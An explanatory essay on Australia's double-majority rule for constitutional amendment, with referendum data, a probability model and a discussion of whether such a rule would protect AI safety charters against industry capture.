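# Double-majority amendment rules for AI governance charters

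## How section 128 works and the argument for applying it to AI rules

Section 128 of the Australian Constitution sets out how Australians can change it. Parliament drafts the change, and voters then accept or reject the exact wording in a national referendum. The change passes only if it wins a majority of all votes cast nationwide and a majority in at least four of the six states. This is a double-majority rule, which counts the votes on a proposal twice, once across all voters and once by constituent unit. A constituent unit is a state, canton, country or class of members whose results are counted separately.

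Whoever writes safety rules for artificial intelligence has to decide how hard those rules should be to change. AI companies and their allies may get the rules weakened if they are easy to change, but rules that are very hard to change will go out of date, which in AI can happen within a year or two. A double majority might prevent the weakening and still let needed changes through. There is no known AI charter that uses the section 128 formula, and no known serious proposal to copy it.

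### From Parliament to the ballot paper

Every proposal starts as a bill in the federal Parliament. The House of Representatives and the Senate must each pass it by an absolute majority, meaning more than half of the chamber's total membership, according to the Parliamentary Education Office's *Referendums and plebiscites*. An absence therefore has the same effect as a vote against the bill.

A bill can also reach the voters when the chambers disagree. Under the full text, which the same office reproduces in *Mode of altering the Constitution*, a chamber that has passed the bill may pass it again after three months if the other chamber rejects it, fails to pass it, or attaches amendments the first will not accept. If the other chamber refuses again, the Governor-General, who represents the Crown, may put the bill to the voters.

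Either chamber can formally use this route against the other, but the Governor-General acts on the advice of ministers, who depend on a majority in the House of Representatives. The Parliament of Australia's *Constitution alteration*, a chapter of its procedural manual, records one attempt by each chamber. In 1914 the Senate passed six bills for a second time after the House had failed to act on them, and asked for a referendum. The Governor-General refused, on ministers' advice. In 1973 the House passed four bills that the Senate would not accept. The House passed them again in 1974, the Senate rejected them again, and the Governor-General sent them to the voters, who rejected all four. The second route therefore helps a government get past a hostile Senate but does little for a Senate whose bills the government opposes.

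The referendum must take place between two and six months after both chambers pass a bill. The text uses "shall", but governments have not always treated it as binding. The Parliament's manual lists seven bills in 1915, two in 1965, five in 1983 and one in 2013 that passed both chambers but never went to a referendum. When critics in 1965 accused the government of flouting the Constitution, the Prime Minister answered that its lawyers thought it could decline to issue the writ, the formal order that starts a referendum. This matters to anyone copying section 128, because the double majority is only the last of several steps and the executive controls an earlier one.

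Before the vote, the members of Parliament who supported the bill write a "Yes" case and those who opposed it write a "No" case. The electoral commission sends both to voters along with the proposed text. According to *Section 128 of the Commonwealth Constitution and Constitutional Change*, a speech by High Court judge Crennan (2013), each case normally runs to no more than 2,000 words and must reach voters at least 14 days before polling day. Ryan Goss, a legal scholar at the Australian National University, writes in The Round Table that Australians know exactly what a "Yes" will do, unlike British voters in the Brexit referendum. He adds that a precise text also gives opponents specific details to attack. In 1999, some of the leading opponents of a proposed republic were republicans who wanted a different way of choosing the president.

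Voting is compulsory for citizens aged 18 and over, and voters write "Yes" or "No" on the ballot paper. Compulsory voting affects what the thresholds mean, because they require a majority of nearly the whole adult population rather than of only the people a campaign persuaded to vote. Most bodies that might vote on AI rules could not compel anyone to take part.

### The two counts

The national count requires "Yes" to win more than half of the votes across the country. The state count requires "Yes" to win more than half of the votes in at least four of the six states, and each state counts once whatever its population. An even split of three states against three defeats the proposal, however large the national majority. In 1974 the government proposed lowering the state requirement to three out of six, but voters rejected the change.

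People who live in the Northern Territory and the Australian Capital Territory, which are not states, originally could not vote in referendums. Voters changed that in May 1977, with 77.72 per cent voting "Yes" and a majority in every state, according to the Australian Electoral Commission's *Referendums*. The Parliament of Australia's *Constitution Alteration (Referendums) 1977* inserted "and Territory" in the two places that say where a proposal goes to the electors, and added a definition of the term, but left "a majority of the States" unchanged. A ballot from Darwin or Canberra therefore counts only towards the national total, while one from Sydney also counts towards the New South Wales total.

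If a proposal wins both majorities, the Governor-General signs it and it becomes part of the Constitution. Changes that would cut a particular state's representation or move its borders also need a majority in that state. The procedure applies to section 128 itself, so the 1974 and 1977 proposals to alter it needed a double majority. Voters have approved eight of the 45 changes put to them since 1901.

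### Why the framers borrowed from Switzerland

The first draft, in 1891, followed an American model. Voters in each state would elect a convention, and a change would pass if conventions in a majority of states approved it. Quick and Garran (1901), in *The Annotated Constitution of the Commonwealth of Australia*, the standard early commentary, report the objection that this gave the states a say but not the people as a whole. Alfred Deakin, later prime minister, added that a convention could only answer yes or no, which the electors could do themselves.

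Delegates also had reasons to fear a plain popular vote. Andrew Thynne of Queensland argued for one, saying that the people were the real sovereign, but others replied that it would sacrifice the smaller colonies. Samuel Griffith doubted that voters would master a complicated document. Switzerland already had a rule that addressed the worry about small colonies. Its constitution changed only with majorities of both the people and the cantons, its member states. The 1891 meeting kept the conventions, but by 1897 the draft sent amendments straight to the electors. Crennan reads the final clause as a compromise in which the national vote represents democracy, the state count represents federalism, and Parliament's role in starting the process represents British-style government.

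The 1897 draft required the states that approved a change to hold a majority of the country's people. A delegate named Lewis pointed out that such a change could pass with most voters against it, if the approving states voted yes narrowly and the others voted no overwhelmingly. Counting the votes directly would have solved this, but women could vote in South Australia and not in the other colonies, so South Australia would have had about twice its proper weight. The framers decided to count votes but halve the tally in any state where women voted. That clause is still in the text, though it has had no effect since federal law made women's suffrage uniform in 1902, as the early commentary *Responsible Government in the Dominions* notes.

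Quick and Garran thought the finished rule would protect the federation and prevent change "in haste or by stealth", without blocking change permanently. They also thought it was much easier to meet than the American procedure, which requires two-thirds of each house of Congress and then three-quarters of the states.

### What counts as an AI governance charter

An AI governance charter is a founding text that sets safety rules for AI and defines who may change them. It can be a constitutional provision, a statute, a treaty or a company document. Existing examples differ widely in how many people must agree to a change.

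The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is a statute that bans some uses of AI and places duties on the developers of others. The European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, can amend it by passing another law. The Council normally needs the votes of 55 per cent of member states representing 65 per cent of the Union's population, so it counts both states and people. But ministers, not citizens, cast those votes, and the same threshold applies to most other EU legislation. The AI Act is therefore not entrenched, meaning that it is no harder to change than an ordinary EU law.

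*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a draft treaty. It would ban new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor runs above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took roughly four times the limit for the ban. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body under it could redraw the categories of banned research. Scher and colleagues deliberately keep the number of parties needed for a change small so that the agreement can respond quickly, which is close to the opposite of the thinking behind section 128.

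The company document is the "constitution" that Anthropic uses to train its model Claude. Anthropic published a short version in 2023 and replaced it in January 2026 with one of 79 pages. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, says that the document makes Anthropic the one that decides. Anthropic also decides which models the document covers, and it includes the general-access models but leaves out some built for special uses. In 2023 Anthropic asked about a thousand Americans to help write principles for a model, and the result overlapped with the company's own principles by roughly half. Abiri objects that the 2026 text doesn't mention this exercise, though Anthropic had no obligation to mention it. A company can usually revise its own AI constitution alone, so a promise in it lasts only as long as the company wants to keep it.

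Researchers have begun to ask who else should hold that power. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) discuss charters for publicly built national models, with Denmark as their example. They would keep a core of commitments relatively fixed and leave the rest open to regular revision by a deliberative body that takes proposals from citizens. They ask which changes should need a higher threshold but do not settle on a number. In their simulation, the charter stayed stable even when half the citizens acted in bad faith, provided that people acting in good faith held three-quarters of the seats in the deliberative body. This is encouraging evidence that a charter can withstand hostile proposals from outside the body, but little evidence that it can withstand a hostile takeover of the body, which the simulation largely assumes will not happen.

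The proposal in the AI literature closest to a double majority is probably a scheme for computer chips. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) imagine AI chips with a secure processor that enforces agreed rules. To change the rules, every member of a small group of "approvers" would have to sign the update with a cryptographic key. The approvers would be major states or blocs, and smaller states could share a key. Aarne and Petrie also consider letting a set share of member states decide by vote, but they expect the great powers to insist on a veto. Both versions count the approval of states or blocs, and neither includes a popular vote.

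### The argument in five premises

The case for putting a double majority into an AI charter rests on a fear of capture. Capture is the steering of a rule or a regulator towards the interests of those it is meant to restrain, against the public interest. If an AI company shaped an amendment so that its own models escaped a safety test the public needed, that would be capture. The argument that a double majority would prevent this, at an acceptable cost, needs five premises:

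1. The safety rules are sound when the charter comes into force.
2. Anyone who wants to weaken the rules has to amend the charter.
3. Two majorities are harder to win than one.
4. An interested party cannot easily capture both majorities together.
5. Changes that the rules really need can still win both.

If all five hold, a double majority will stop most bad amendments and pass most good ones. The following sections test them.

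The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the charter is sound at the start, which is easy to accept. An amendment rule protects whatever is in the text, so if industry lobbyists write the first version, a double-majority requirement will make it hard for the public to change. The chip scheme shows how a charter that begins with weak rules and a high threshold for change could stay weak for a long time, even without lobbying. Aarne and Petrie like its requirement of unanimous approval because it guards against abuse, such as a new rule aimed at one country's chips. But they concede that a new restriction would then have to wait until the approver least concerned about risk agreed to it.

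A safety rule can also become weaker without an amendment. Scher and colleagues point out that developers get more capability out of the same amount of computing every year, as algorithms and data improve. A ban on training above 10²⁴ operations therefore permits more dangerous models over time, even though its wording stays the same. A company that likes this trend has no reason to propose an amendment, so the people who want to lower the limit are the ones who would have to win the double majority.

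Adding a second condition can never make a proposal easier to pass, so the third premise is true as far as it goes, but the extra difficulty falls on reformers and lobbyists alike. A double majority protects against capture in particular only if the second count reflects something the first does not. Under section 128, both counts use the same ballots, except that ballots from the territories count only toward the national majority, and one advertising campaign can reach all the voters. Whether the state count would stop a captured proposal that had won nationally depends on how much voters' views differ between states.

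Quick and Garran thought even a needed amendment should wait until there was strong evidence that it was "desirable, irresistible, and inevitable". Crennan thought in 2013 that the record fit their view, since almost no change had passed unless it was inevitable, though she noted that party politics might be more to blame than the rule. A country can usually wait that long to adjust its senators' terms, but the evidence that makes a change to an AI safety rule irresistible might be an accident. Quick and Garran's partial remedy was to keep ordinary legislation out of a charter so that lawmakers could deal with new problems as they arose. For AI, this would mean entrenching a few basic duties and leaving numbers such as training limits to an easier procedure, although a loose enough limit can leave a basic duty with no practical effect.

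## What a second majority adds to the first

A second majority doesn't always make a proposal harder to pass. Tsebelis explains in *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity* that a further condition has no effect when every change that meets the old conditions would also meet the new one. For example, if the voters' views lie between those of two parliamentary chambers, a bill that satisfies both chambers will also satisfy the voters, so a compulsory referendum won't block any bills.

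In Australia, the requirement to win the national vote has usually had little effect. The Tally Room, an elections website, compared the national Yes vote with the Yes vote in the fourth-best state, which decides whether a proposal wins the four states it needs. The fourth-best state's Yes vote was lower in 42 of the 44 referendums before 2023. A proposal that narrowly won four states would therefore nearly always have won nationally too, and no proposal has ever won four states but lost the national vote.

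Among Australian referendums, a 1910 proposal on state debts came closest to winning most states but losing the national vote. Only 33.3 per cent of voters in New South Wales, the most populous state, supported it, compared with at least 64.5 per cent in every other state. It passed with 54.95 per cent of the national vote. If support had been about five points lower everywhere, the vote in New South Wales would have been enough to defeat it nationally, despite large majorities in the other five states. Requiring both majorities can therefore protect large states, as well as small ones, from being outvoted by the others.

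### Rules that resemble a double majority

A supermajority rule keeps a single count and raises the threshold, most often to three-fifths or two-thirds, according to *Constitutional Amendment Procedures* (Böckenförde, 2017), a guide for people who draft constitutions. Where the votes come from makes no difference. A 60 per cent rule with no state count would have reversed two of the results in the Parliament of Australia's *Referendums to alter the Constitution*. In 1977 a plan to hold elections for both federal chambers at the same time won 62.22 per cent of the vote but only three of the six states, so it failed. In 1946 a proposal on social services won 54.39 per cent and carried every state, so it passed.

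Under a supermajority rule, an amendment depends on the most reluctant voters whose support it needs. In one of Tsebelis's examples, seven legislators are lined up from left to right, and six of them must agree to amend the constitution. Three then move far to the right, two move a little, and the two on the left stay where they were. The constitution cannot change, because any amendment needs the vote of the second legislator from the left, who still prefers the old text. Under section 128, the state with the fourth-highest Yes vote is in the same position, however far opinion has moved in the other states.

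With two legislative chambers, different people cast the two sets of votes. Przeworski (2009), in *Neutrality, Supermajority, and Its Institutional Implementations*, asks what a second chamber adds when both draw their members from a single pool. If 120 legislators are split into two chambers of 60 without regard to their opinions, a bare majority of the 120 should also be a bare majority in each chamber, and the second chamber adds nothing. But if 62.5 per cent of a bill's supporters sit in the lower chamber, a bill with 80 supporters has 50 votes there and 30 in the upper chamber, which is exactly half and not enough. The bill then needs more than two-thirds of all the legislators to pass, although no rule sets that threshold.

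The result for an unbiased split holds on average. With only a few groups, chance differences between them can defeat a narrow majority quite often. Przeworski also objects that such devices protect whatever is already in force, good or bad, and would prefer explicit rules about which issues need more than a simple majority. This seems a fair criticism of applying a double majority to a whole AI charter, because some of its text will be much more worth protecting than the rest.

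A second chamber can also block a minority that has gained control of the first. *Towards a theory of bicameralism* (Grofman, Brunell and Feld, 2012) restates an argument that the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made in their 1962 chapter *The Bicameral Legislature*. In principle, a quarter of the voters can control a single chamber, because they need only just over half the votes in just over half the districts. They can then pass a bill that most people mildly oppose, if they care more about it and trade their support on other bills for it. A second chamber with the same districts doesn't help, because the same quarter controls both. If the two sets of districts cut across each other as much as possible, the winning coalition needs a quarter of the voters for each chamber, minus the one-sixteenth counted twice, which comes to seven-sixteenths, or about 44 per cent.

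A national referendum already requires more than half of the people voting, so the state count can only stop proposals that most voters supported. That helps against capture only if companies can persuade a majority of voters to back a bad change, for example through advertising. If the members of an AI charter vote through delegates, as in a treaty, a minority might control the first count, and a second count on a different basis would be more useful.

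A turnout quorum sets a minimum number of participants. In June 2025 between 87 and 89 per cent of Italian voters backed four proposals to repeal labour laws, Il Sole 24 Ore reported while counting continued. Only 30.6 per cent of the electorate took part, and the rules required more than half, so all four failed. Opponents of a change can exploit a quorum by staying at home, but under a double majority they have to vote, because an abstention helps neither side. The two rules can also be combined. Böckenförde notes that in Kenya, turnout in a constitutional referendum must reach 20 per cent in a majority of the country's subunits. Some countries, including Estonia and Jamaica, instead make the legislature pass an amendment twice with a gap in between, which tests whether support lasts.

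Under unanimity, every unit has a veto. Canada's general rule for amending its constitution requires the federal Parliament and seven of the ten provincial legislatures, representing at least half the population. But some matters need all ten, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Meech Lake Accord*. The Meech Lake Accord of 1987, a package of amendments about Quebec's place in the federation, included such matters. It failed in 1990 because Newfoundland and Manitoba did not support it, as Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Meech Lake* recounts. The other eight provinces, which included Ontario and Quebec, would easily have met the general rule.

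Amendment 4, on Missouri's ballot in August 2026, would have required any constitutional amendment proposed by citizens to win a majority statewide and in all eight of the state's congressional districts. KSMU's *Missouri voters passed a sales tax cap* (2026) applies this rule to a 2016 amendment against new sales taxes, which won nearly 57 per cent of the statewide vote but lost one district, around St. Louis, by about 31,500 votes. The 2016 amendment would have failed under Amendment 4 but passed under an Australian-style rule, which requires a majority in most districts.

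Garrett Hawkins, president of the Missouri Farm Bureau, supported Amendment 4 because campaigns could otherwise concentrate on a few cities and ignore everyone else. This is a reasonable argument for some geographic test, but it doesn't show that a single district should be able to defeat the other seven. Voters rejected the proposal, with 81.7 per cent against it when the race was called (KCUR, 2026).

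### A model with six equal states

A simple model gives a rough estimate of how often a state count would stop a proposal that most voters supported. Suppose a country has six states of equal size, and the Yes share in each differs from the national share by a random amount. These differences are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, so about two-thirds of states will be within 4 points of the national figure. They are also independent, so an unusually high Yes vote in one state doesn't make a high or low vote in another more likely.

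If the national Yes vote is *m* per cent, the chance that a particular state votes Yes is *p* = Φ((*m* − 50) / 4), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At a national vote of 52 per cent, *p* is about 0.69. The chance that at least four of the six states vote Yes is 15*p*⁴(1 − *p*)² + 6*p*⁵(1 − *p*) + *p*⁶, where 15 is the number of ways to choose four states out of six and 6 is the number of ways to choose five. At a national vote of 52 per cent, that chance is 73 per cent. The table also gives results for a country with twenty states, where a majority is eleven.

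| National Yes vote | Chance of carrying 4 of 6 states | Chance of carrying 11 of 20 states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 34% | 41% |
| 51% | 54% | 75% |
| 52% | 73% | 94% |
| 53% | 87% | 99% |
| 54% | 95% | over 99% |
| 55% | 98% | over 99% |

A proposal that barely wins the national vote also wins at least four of the six states only about a third of the time. One reason is that the states split three to three in 31 per cent of cases, and a tie defeats the proposal. Among proposals that win 55 per cent of the national vote, the state requirement blocks only about one in fifty.

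The chance of success depends heavily on how much the states differ. If the standard deviation is 8 points instead of 4, a 52 per cent national vote carries four states only 54 per cent of the time, and a 55 per cent vote does so 80 per cent of the time. If it is 1 point, a 52 per cent vote almost never fails. The chance also depends on whether the states vote independently. If they form two blocs of three, and the states in each bloc always vote together, either bloc can defeat a proposal by itself. With a standard deviation of 4 points, this lowers the chance of success at 52 per cent from 73 to 48 per cent. The failed 1977 proposal on simultaneous elections had roughly this two-bloc pattern, with at least 65 per cent support in three states and no more than 48.5 per cent in any of the others.

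The model also has a technical flaw: it lets the average of the six state results differ slightly from the national vote, which is impossible when the states are of equal size. Forcing the two to match lowers the chance of success to about 23 per cent when the national vote is 50 per cent, and raises it to above 80 per cent when the national vote is 52 per cent. The effect of the state count is then even more concentrated in close votes.

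The assumption of equal size is a bigger problem. In the model, the Yes vote in the fourth-best state is on average only 0.8 points below the national vote. The Tally Room found that the average gap in Australia's actual referendums was 3.76 points. The real gap is larger because proposals have usually been more popular in the more populous states, so the small states tend to pull the state count towards No. Lowering every state's expected result by 3 points, while keeping the national vote the same, widens the model's gap to 3.8 points. A 52 per cent national vote then carries four states only 18 per cent of the time, and a 55 per cent vote does so 73 per cent of the time. This agrees with The Tally Room's conclusion that Yes usually needs closer to 55 per cent than 50.

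The effect of a second majority on an AI charter would therefore depend on whether small members tended to differ from large ones about safety. If small members were usually more reluctant to change the rules, the second count would work much like an unstated supermajority requirement. If members' views were unrelated to their size, the second count would mostly affect close votes.

### How the number of units changes the threshold

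A majority of six states is four, or two-thirds, while a majority of twenty would be eleven, or 55 per cent. In the table, the chance of passing with a 52 per cent national vote rises from 73 per cent with six states to 94 per cent with twenty. With more states, random differences between them matter less and ties are rarer.

Ties make a large difference when there are few units. If Australia had a seventh state, four would still be a majority, and the chance of success with 52 per cent support would rise from 73 to 86 per cent. The failed 1974 proposal to make three states enough would have raised it to 92 per cent. The Swiss Green Party suggested a similar change in 2020, after an initiative won 50.7 per cent of the vote but failed to win a majority of the cantons. Under its proposal, described in Année Politique Suisse's *Qualifiziertes Ständemehr bei Doppelmehr-Abstimmungen*, it would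 take a two-thirds majority of the cantons to block a change that most voters supported.

The effect is largest in a charter with very few members. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would begin with a council of only the United States and China. A majority of two members is both, so requiring a majority of members would mean requiring unanimity. With three members, two would be enough. A majority of the European Union's 27 countries, by contrast, is 14, and in the model a 52 per cent vote carries that many 98 per cent of the time. Real differences of opinion between European countries are probably much larger than 4 points on many issues, so the true figure could be a lot lower. Drafters should work out what "a majority of members" means for the membership they expect, and check it again whenever membership changes.

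### How few voters can block a change

A blocking minority is the smallest group of voters or units that can defeat a proposal. In Australia, No voters can defeat a proposal by preventing a Yes majority in three of the six states. If the states were equal in size, this would take half the voters in three states, or a quarter of the national electorate. With twenty equal states, it would take half the voters in ten, which is also a quarter. Going from six states to twenty therefore doesn't reduce the blocking minority, but differences in the states' size do.

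The three smallest Australian states are Western Australia, South Australia and Tasmania. The latest enrolment figures from the AEC, the country's electoral commission, are:

| State | Enrolled voters | Half of them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Western Australia | 1,914,760 | 957,380 |
| South Australia | 1,323,057 | 661,529 |
| Tasmania | 414,324 | 207,162 |
| Total | 3,652,141 | 1,826,071 |

In Australia, half the voters in each of the three least populous states can block an amendment by voting No, because a state with a tied vote doesn't count as a Yes. The smallest blocking minority is therefore 9.9 per cent of the country's 18,367,806 enrolled voters, assuming that every enrolled person casts a valid vote. If everyone else voted Yes, the proposal would have about 90 per cent support and would still fail.

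New South Wales has about 14 times as many voters as Tasmania, but each counts as one state. Without the national count, this inequality could let a minority pass a change. Just over half the voters in the four smallest states, about 20 per cent of the national electorate, could carry those states and so pass the change. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis (2012)* calls it a "referendum paradox" when one side wins most of the districts but loses the overall vote. A double majority prevents Yes from winning this way, but it also lets a minority in the right states defeat a majority.

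A proposal with 90 per cent support is unlikely to fail, because the No voters would have to make up exactly half the voters in three states and be absent everywhere else. Sager and Vatter's *Föderalismus contra Demokratie* (2013) puts the smallest possible blocking minority in Switzerland at about 9 per cent of the electorate. In a 1994 Swiss vote on easier citizenship for young foreigners, the actual blocking minority was less than 18 per cent of those voting, or about twice the theoretical minimum.

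Missouri's all-districts rule would have allowed an even smaller group to block a change. With eight equal districts, half the voters in one district would be 6.25 per cent of the total. KSMU reports a lower figure, about 156,000 voters or 5.3 per cent of those who voted in the 2024 governor's race, because turnout differs between districts. A treaty that counted countries equally would also let a small share of people block a change if the countries' populations differed much more than those of the Australian states. A few small countries could then keep an outdated AI safety rule in force, and a company that wanted to keep it would have to persuade only those countries.

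## What the Australian and Swiss votes show

Australia's requirement that a majority of states approve a constitutional amendment has decided few results, although in theory it lets fewer than a tenth of voters block one. Australians have voted on 45 proposals since 1901 and approved eight, the last three in 1977. Five others won the national vote but failed because too few states supported them. The remaining 32 lost the national vote, so they would also have failed under a simple-majority rule.

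### The five proposals that only the states defeated

The Australian Electoral Commission counts five proposals that won a majority of votes nationally but not in most states. The last column of the table gives the fourth-highest Yes vote among the states, which had to be above 50 per cent for the proposal to pass.

| Proposal | National Yes vote | States won | Fourth-best state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
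| Aviation, 1937 | 53.56% | 2 | 47.25% |
| Marketing of farm products, 1946 | 50.57% | 3 | 48.74% |
| Industrial employment, 1946 | 50.30% | 3 | 48.20% |
| Simultaneous elections, 1977 | 62.22% | 3 | 48.47% |
| Terms of senators, 1984 | 50.64% | 2 | 46.47% |

Three of the five won less than 51 per cent of the national vote, and a state count should matter most in votes that close. The exception is the 1977 proposal to hold House and Senate elections on the same day, which about five in eight voters supported. Opponents said it would weaken the Senate, where every state has the same number of seats. Queensland, Western Australia and Tasmania, all among the less populous states, voted No. This is probably the clearest case of the state count working as the framers intended.

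Governments put much the same idea to voters three times. In 1974 the conservative parties opposed it, and it won 48.3 per cent of the vote and one state. Those parties proposed it themselves in 1977, after taking office, and the Yes vote rose by 14 points. A Labor government tried again in 1984, this time by changing senators' terms. A majority of voters supported the idea twice, but it never won four states.

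None of the five proposals was an attempt by a company or an industry to escape a rule, so the Australian record has no direct example of the state count stopping capture. Three of them would have given the federal Parliament more power to regulate. The 1946 marketing proposal, for example, would have let it regulate the organised sale of farm products without being bound by the constitutional guarantee of free trade between the states, according to Electoral Geography's *Australia. Referendum, 1946*.

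Also, no Australian proposal has won four or more states and lost the national vote. In the Parliament of Australia's list of results up to 1999, every proposal that won at least four states passed. The only vote since, in 2023, was on the Voice, a body that would have advised Parliament on behalf of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people. The proposal won no states, according to the final count in the Australian Electoral Commission's *2023 Referendum* (2023). Of the 37 proposals that failed, 12 won no states, seven won one, five won two and 13 won three. Of the eight that passed, seven won all six states and one, on state debts in 1910, won five, so no proposal has won exactly four.

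### Recounting the votes under other rules

Because the results for each state are public, anyone can recount them under a different rule.

| Rule | Proposals that pass, out of 45 |
| --- | --- |
| National majority and all six states | 7 |
| National majority and four states (the present rule) | 8 |
| National majority and three states | 11 |
| National majority alone | 13 |
| Three states alone | 21 |

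If the rule had required majorities in only three states, both of the failed 1946 proposals and the 1977 proposal would have passed. The 1984 proposal would still have failed, because South Australia, the state with the third-highest Yes vote, voted 49.98 per cent Yes. Voters rejected a proposal to adopt this three-state rule in 1974. Had they accepted it, the only later result to change would have been the one in 1977.

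The last row shows why the national count would matter more if the state requirement were lower. Ten proposals won exactly three states but narrowly lost the national vote, each with at least 48.6 per cent. They also fell short of the present state requirement, but if three states had been enough, only the national count would have stopped them.

These recounts assume that everyone would have voted the same way under another rule, which is unlikely. Governments choose their proposals with the threshold in mind, and campaigners go where they can change the result. If a national majority had been enough in 1977, opponents would have had to campaign harder in Sydney and Melbourne. The recounts are better evidence of how close past votes were than of what a different rule would have produced.

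The requirement to win a majority of states is hard to blame for Australia's long run of failed referendums since 1977. Of the nine proposals put to voters since then, eight lost the national vote and did not win a single state. Only the 1984 proposal on senators' terms would have passed under a simple majority rule.

### What voters refused

Kildea (2025), in *Getting to Yes*, a study by a constitutional lawyer at the University of New South Wales, counts 24 proposals that would have increased federal power. Voters approved only three of them, on state debts in 1910, social services in 1946 and Aboriginal people in 1967. They rejected all 17 that would have increased federal power over the economy, along with four others. Sorting the remaining 16 failures by subject gives this table:

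| What the failed proposal would have changed | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Federal power over the economy | 17 |
| Other federal powers | 4 |
| Parliament and elections | 7 |
| Local government and relations between governments | 4 |
| The republic, the preamble and the Voice | 3 |
| Individual rights | 1 |
| The amendment rule itself | 1 |

Australian voters have refused to limit government power as well as to extend it. The proposal with the lowest Yes vote of all, at 30.8 per cent, was the 1988 proposal on rights and freedoms, which would have limited governments by strengthening trial by jury, religious freedom and compensation for property that governments take.

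The 17 economic proposals are the more worrying part of the record for an AI charter, because tightening a safety rule will often mean asking voters to give a regulator more power over an industry. No proposal of that kind has ever passed in Australia, though two won a majority of the national vote in 1946.

The states most likely to vote No have also changed. Up to 1944, New South Wales supported only four of 19 proposals and Western Australia supported 15. Since 1946, New South Wales has supported 14 of 26 and Western Australia eight. A drafter in 1920 looking for a cautious state to check the others would have picked New South Wales, which would have been the wrong choice for the second half of the century. Similarly, the members of an AI charter that seem most committed to safety when it is signed may not stay that way.

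### Trusts in 1913 and communists in 1951

Early Labor governments wanted the federal Parliament to be able to control trusts, groups of companies that combine to dominate a market. In 1911 they put two broad proposals to voters, one on trade, companies and employment, and the other on taking over monopolies. Each won about 39 per cent of the vote. In 1913 the government split the same subjects into six questions and held the vote on the day of a federal election. Each question won between 49.1 and 49.8 per cent of the national vote and a majority in three states.

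Victoria was the fourth-best state on all six questions, with at least 48.79 per cent. An extra 1.3 percentage points in each state would have passed all of them. Another government tried again in 1919 with two proposals, which won 49.65 and 48.64 per cent nationally. This time the states were much further apart. Victoria voted about 64 per cent Yes, but the fourth-best state, New South Wales, was at 40 per cent or below. Either proposal would have failed the state requirement even if it had narrowly won the national vote.

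The 1951 proposal concerned liberty. After the High Court struck down a law banning the Communist Party, Robert Menzies's government asked voters for power to make laws about communists and communism. The proposal won 49.44 per cent of the vote and three states. Victoria again had the fourth-highest Yes vote, at 48.71 per cent, so an extra 1.3 percentage points in every state would have passed this proposal too.

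Voters thus came equally close to letting Parliament restrain big companies in 1913 and to letting it ban a political party in 1951. Someone who is glad that the threshold stopped the party ban has to accept that it also stopped the restraints on companies, although later court rulings gave Parliament much of that power anyway. The state count didn't affect the results in either year, because the proposals lost nationally. Both thresholds apply regardless of what a proposal would do, and the same would be true in an AI charter.

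### State referendums, which need only one majority

Some parts of Australia's state constitutions can change only if a simple majority of the state's voters agrees, with no second count by region. In Kildea's comparison of state and federal votes, voters approved nine of the 12 state proposals, or 75 per cent, and 18 per cent of federal proposals. Since 1977 they have approved eight of nine state proposals and no federal ones.

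This looks like good evidence about the effect of a second majority, since the two kinds of referendum share a population, a political culture and much the same parties. Compulsory voting doesn't explain the difference either, because it applied to all 12 state votes but not to the first 13 federal ones. Kildea examines each of the 12 state votes using newspaper reports, parliamentary records and results in individual electorates, and considers six possible causes: the proposal itself, support from the parties, timing, voters' knowledge, the campaigns and the party in government. Kildea leaves out advisory votes on policy and a 1903 vote that offered three options.

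The twelve votes come from only three states. New South Wales held eight, Queensland three and South Australia one. Kildea warns that nobody can know what the record would look like if Victoria, Western Australia and Tasmania had held votes too. With so few votes, two or three different results would noticeably change the success rate.

Counting rules can explain only a small part of the gap between state and federal success rates. Without the state count, the federal success rate would have been 13 in 45, or 29 per cent, still 46 percentage points below the state rate. The average Yes vote was also higher in state referendums, at 62.6 per cent compared with 50.1 per cent in federal ones. A second count can turn a narrow win into a loss, but it doesn't directly change how anyone votes. Kildea also guesses that the narrowest state successes, such as New South Wales in 1933 with 51.5 per cent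 and Queensland in 2016 with 53 per cent, would have failed under a more demanding rule. If both had failed, the state success rate would have been 58 per cent, still more than three times the federal rate.

Support from the main opposition party has a much stronger connection with the results:

| | State proposals approved | Federal proposals approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main opposition party in support | 7 of 7 | 8 of 11 |
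| No such support | 2 of 5 | 0 of 34 |

State proposals with support from both sides won 73 per cent of the vote on average, and the others won 48 per cent. Most scholars count the 1946 federal proposal on social services as having support from both sides. Kildea notes that this classification is doubtful because the opposition Liberal Party took no official position, although its leader was in favour.

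Both major parties supported seven of the 12 state proposals but only about a quarter of the federal ones. If federal governments had won bipartisan support as often as state governments did, and the same share of bipartisan proposals had passed, the federal success rate would have been about 42 per cent, a bigger improvement than removing the state count would give. This calculation is rough, since parties may agree on a proposal because it is popular or unimportant. Kildea attributes much of the agreement in the states to the choice of fairly uncontroversial subjects, such as electoral boundaries and the length of parliamentary terms.

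Queensland has voted twice on longer parliamentary terms, both times on a Labor government's proposal. In 1991 the National Party campaigned against terms of up to four years, and the proposal won 48.8 per cent of the vote. In 2016 the main opposition party supported fixed four-year terms, and the proposal won 53 per cent. The proposals were not identical and were 25 years apart, but the results fit the general pattern that proposals do better with opposition support.

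When the federal government proposed four-year terms in 1988, the proposal won only 32.9 per cent of the vote and no states. Opponents repeated arguments from the state campaigns, but they could also argue that the change would disadvantage small states, and they used the slogan "No more power to Canberra". Kildea sees this as one way in which a federal constitution is harder to amend, whatever the voting rule. A proposal affects the interests of several governments, and each of them can campaign against it. The same would probably be true of an AI charter among countries.

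State governments can also make most constitutional changes by ordinary law, and need a referendum for only a few parts. New South Wales and Queensland extended lower-house terms from three years to four by referendum, but the other four state parliaments made the change themselves. Federal governments need a referendum for every change to the wording of the national constitution. State governments may therefore choose referendum subjects well partly because they have another way to make the difficult changes.

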